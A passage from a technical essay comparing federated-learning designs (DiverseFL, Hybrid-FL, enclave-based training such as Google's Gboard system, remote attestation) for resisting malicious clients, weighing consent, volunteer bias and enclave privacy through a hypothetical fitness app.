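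Even if that arrangement is lawful, the company would be training only on volunteers. Volunteer bias would then affect the whole training population under DiverseFL, rather than just the reference, as it does with a shared sample. If 1% of users agreed, the company would have 10,000 clients instead of a million. Attackers would have good reason to agree, so their share of the clients could rise sharply, as it can among volunteers for a shared sample.

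Prakash and Avestimehr argue that clients have an incentive to share data because sharing it greatly improves the model. That may be true for a few hospitals, each of which supplies a large part of the data. The argument is less convincing for the fitness app, because one user's three recordings hardly change a model trained on a million phones, and she gets the improved model whether or not she uploads them.

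The enclave may make people more willing to agree, but the company would still have to ask them, because even an encrypted upload takes recordings off the phone.

### Pooling data to improve accuracy

Two earlier proposals also gave a federated system some central data. They aimed to improve accuracy on non-IID data and did not test attacks.

In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten clients, giving each client only one class. Plain averaging reached about 44% accuracy. They then sent every client a common set of images from all ten classes. A shared set one tenth the size of the clients' combined data raised accuracy to 74.12%, and the largest set raised it to 78.72%.

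The shared set was only a tenth the size of the clients' combined data, but its 4,000 images were as many as each client already had, so it doubled every client's training data. In the fitness app, a tenth of all the data would be 30 million recordings. The shared images came from a part of CIFAR-10 separate from the clients' data, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as "not privacy sensitive". If the company shared real users' recordings this way, it would be sending them to other people's phones, including any that belonged to attackers.

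*Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (Yoshida, Nishio and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a consented sample, because it let clients choose whether to upload their data. In the simulation, 1% of the 1,000 clients allowed uploads. The server trained a model on the uploaded images and averaged it with the clients' models. The paper reports that when most clients had images from only a few classes, accuracy was 13.5% higher on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% higher on pictures of clothing than with a similar method that used no uploads.

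Part of that gain came from client selection, because some versions of Hybrid-FL also chose training clients to balance the classes. In a CIFAR-10 test where clients held about four classes on average, accuracy was 70.7% without uploads. Adding uploads without changing how clients were chosen raised it to between 72.1% and 73.1%. Also choosing clients to balance the classes raised it to between 75.0% and 75.6%.

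Yoshida and colleagues expected that payments or free subscriptions would persuade a few clients to upload data. They also noted that if the incentives were large enough, the server might collect so much data that it no longer needed federated learning. In their simulation, they picked the ten clients who allowed uploads at random, so the results don't show how well the method works with real volunteers. But clients who refused could still train, which makes Hybrid-FL a better model for consent than DiverseFL.

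### Enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Enclaves used to be too slow for much of this work. In *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021) had clients send encrypted updates, but no training data, to an enclave that checked for outliers. The enclave had to compare every pair of clients, so the work grew with the square of the number of clients. The researchers masked the updates with random noise and moved the comparisons to graphics processors, which made the system more than six times as fast.

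By September 2026, Google was running the training itself inside enclaves. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system for Gboard in which phones upload encrypted raw training data and enclaves on Google's servers do all the training. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process its data. A separate key service, also running in enclaves, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The uploads expire after a set time, but the system enforces this limit only on a best-effort basis.

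This goes much further than uploading a 1% sample. Because Google's program computes the updates from the uploaded data, a malicious phone can no longer send an arbitrary update, but it can still upload false data. DiverseFL's comparison would help little here, since the update and the reference would both come from data the attacker supplied.

A shared consented sample could still be useful in such a system, because a program in the enclave could score each person's contribution against it. The published design does not include this scoring. The public log would also reveal the scoring rule to attackers, so the defense would have to work even when they knew it.

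According to Daly and colleagues, phone owners can opt out of training. Unlike a consented sample, an opt-out system can include people who never made a choice. A company that copied Google's design in the EU would need to check whether an opt-out met the rules on reading data from a phone.

Another approach puts the trusted hardware on the client, so no training data has to leave it. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Raspberry Pi computers. A protected recorder on each device tracks how the training program runs and signs a report, and the server accepts the update only if the program ran as specified. This check avoids penalizing honest clients for unusual data. It should catch a client that skips training or alters its update. However, a client that labeled its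 stair recordings "sitting" before training would apparently pass, because the program would run correctly on the false labels.

These systems are only as private as the enclaves they rely on. Prakash and Avestimehr do not address side channels, which leak information indirectly from a running program, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limitations. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) has clients help audit the server's enclave. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, argue that existing designs rely too heavily on the server's enclave, and propose several enclaves that share a tamper-resistant record. If an enclave's isolation failed under DiverseFL, the fitness company would expose up to three million recordings from a million people. If it had put the consented sample in the same enclave instead, it would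 expose 800 recordings from 200 people.
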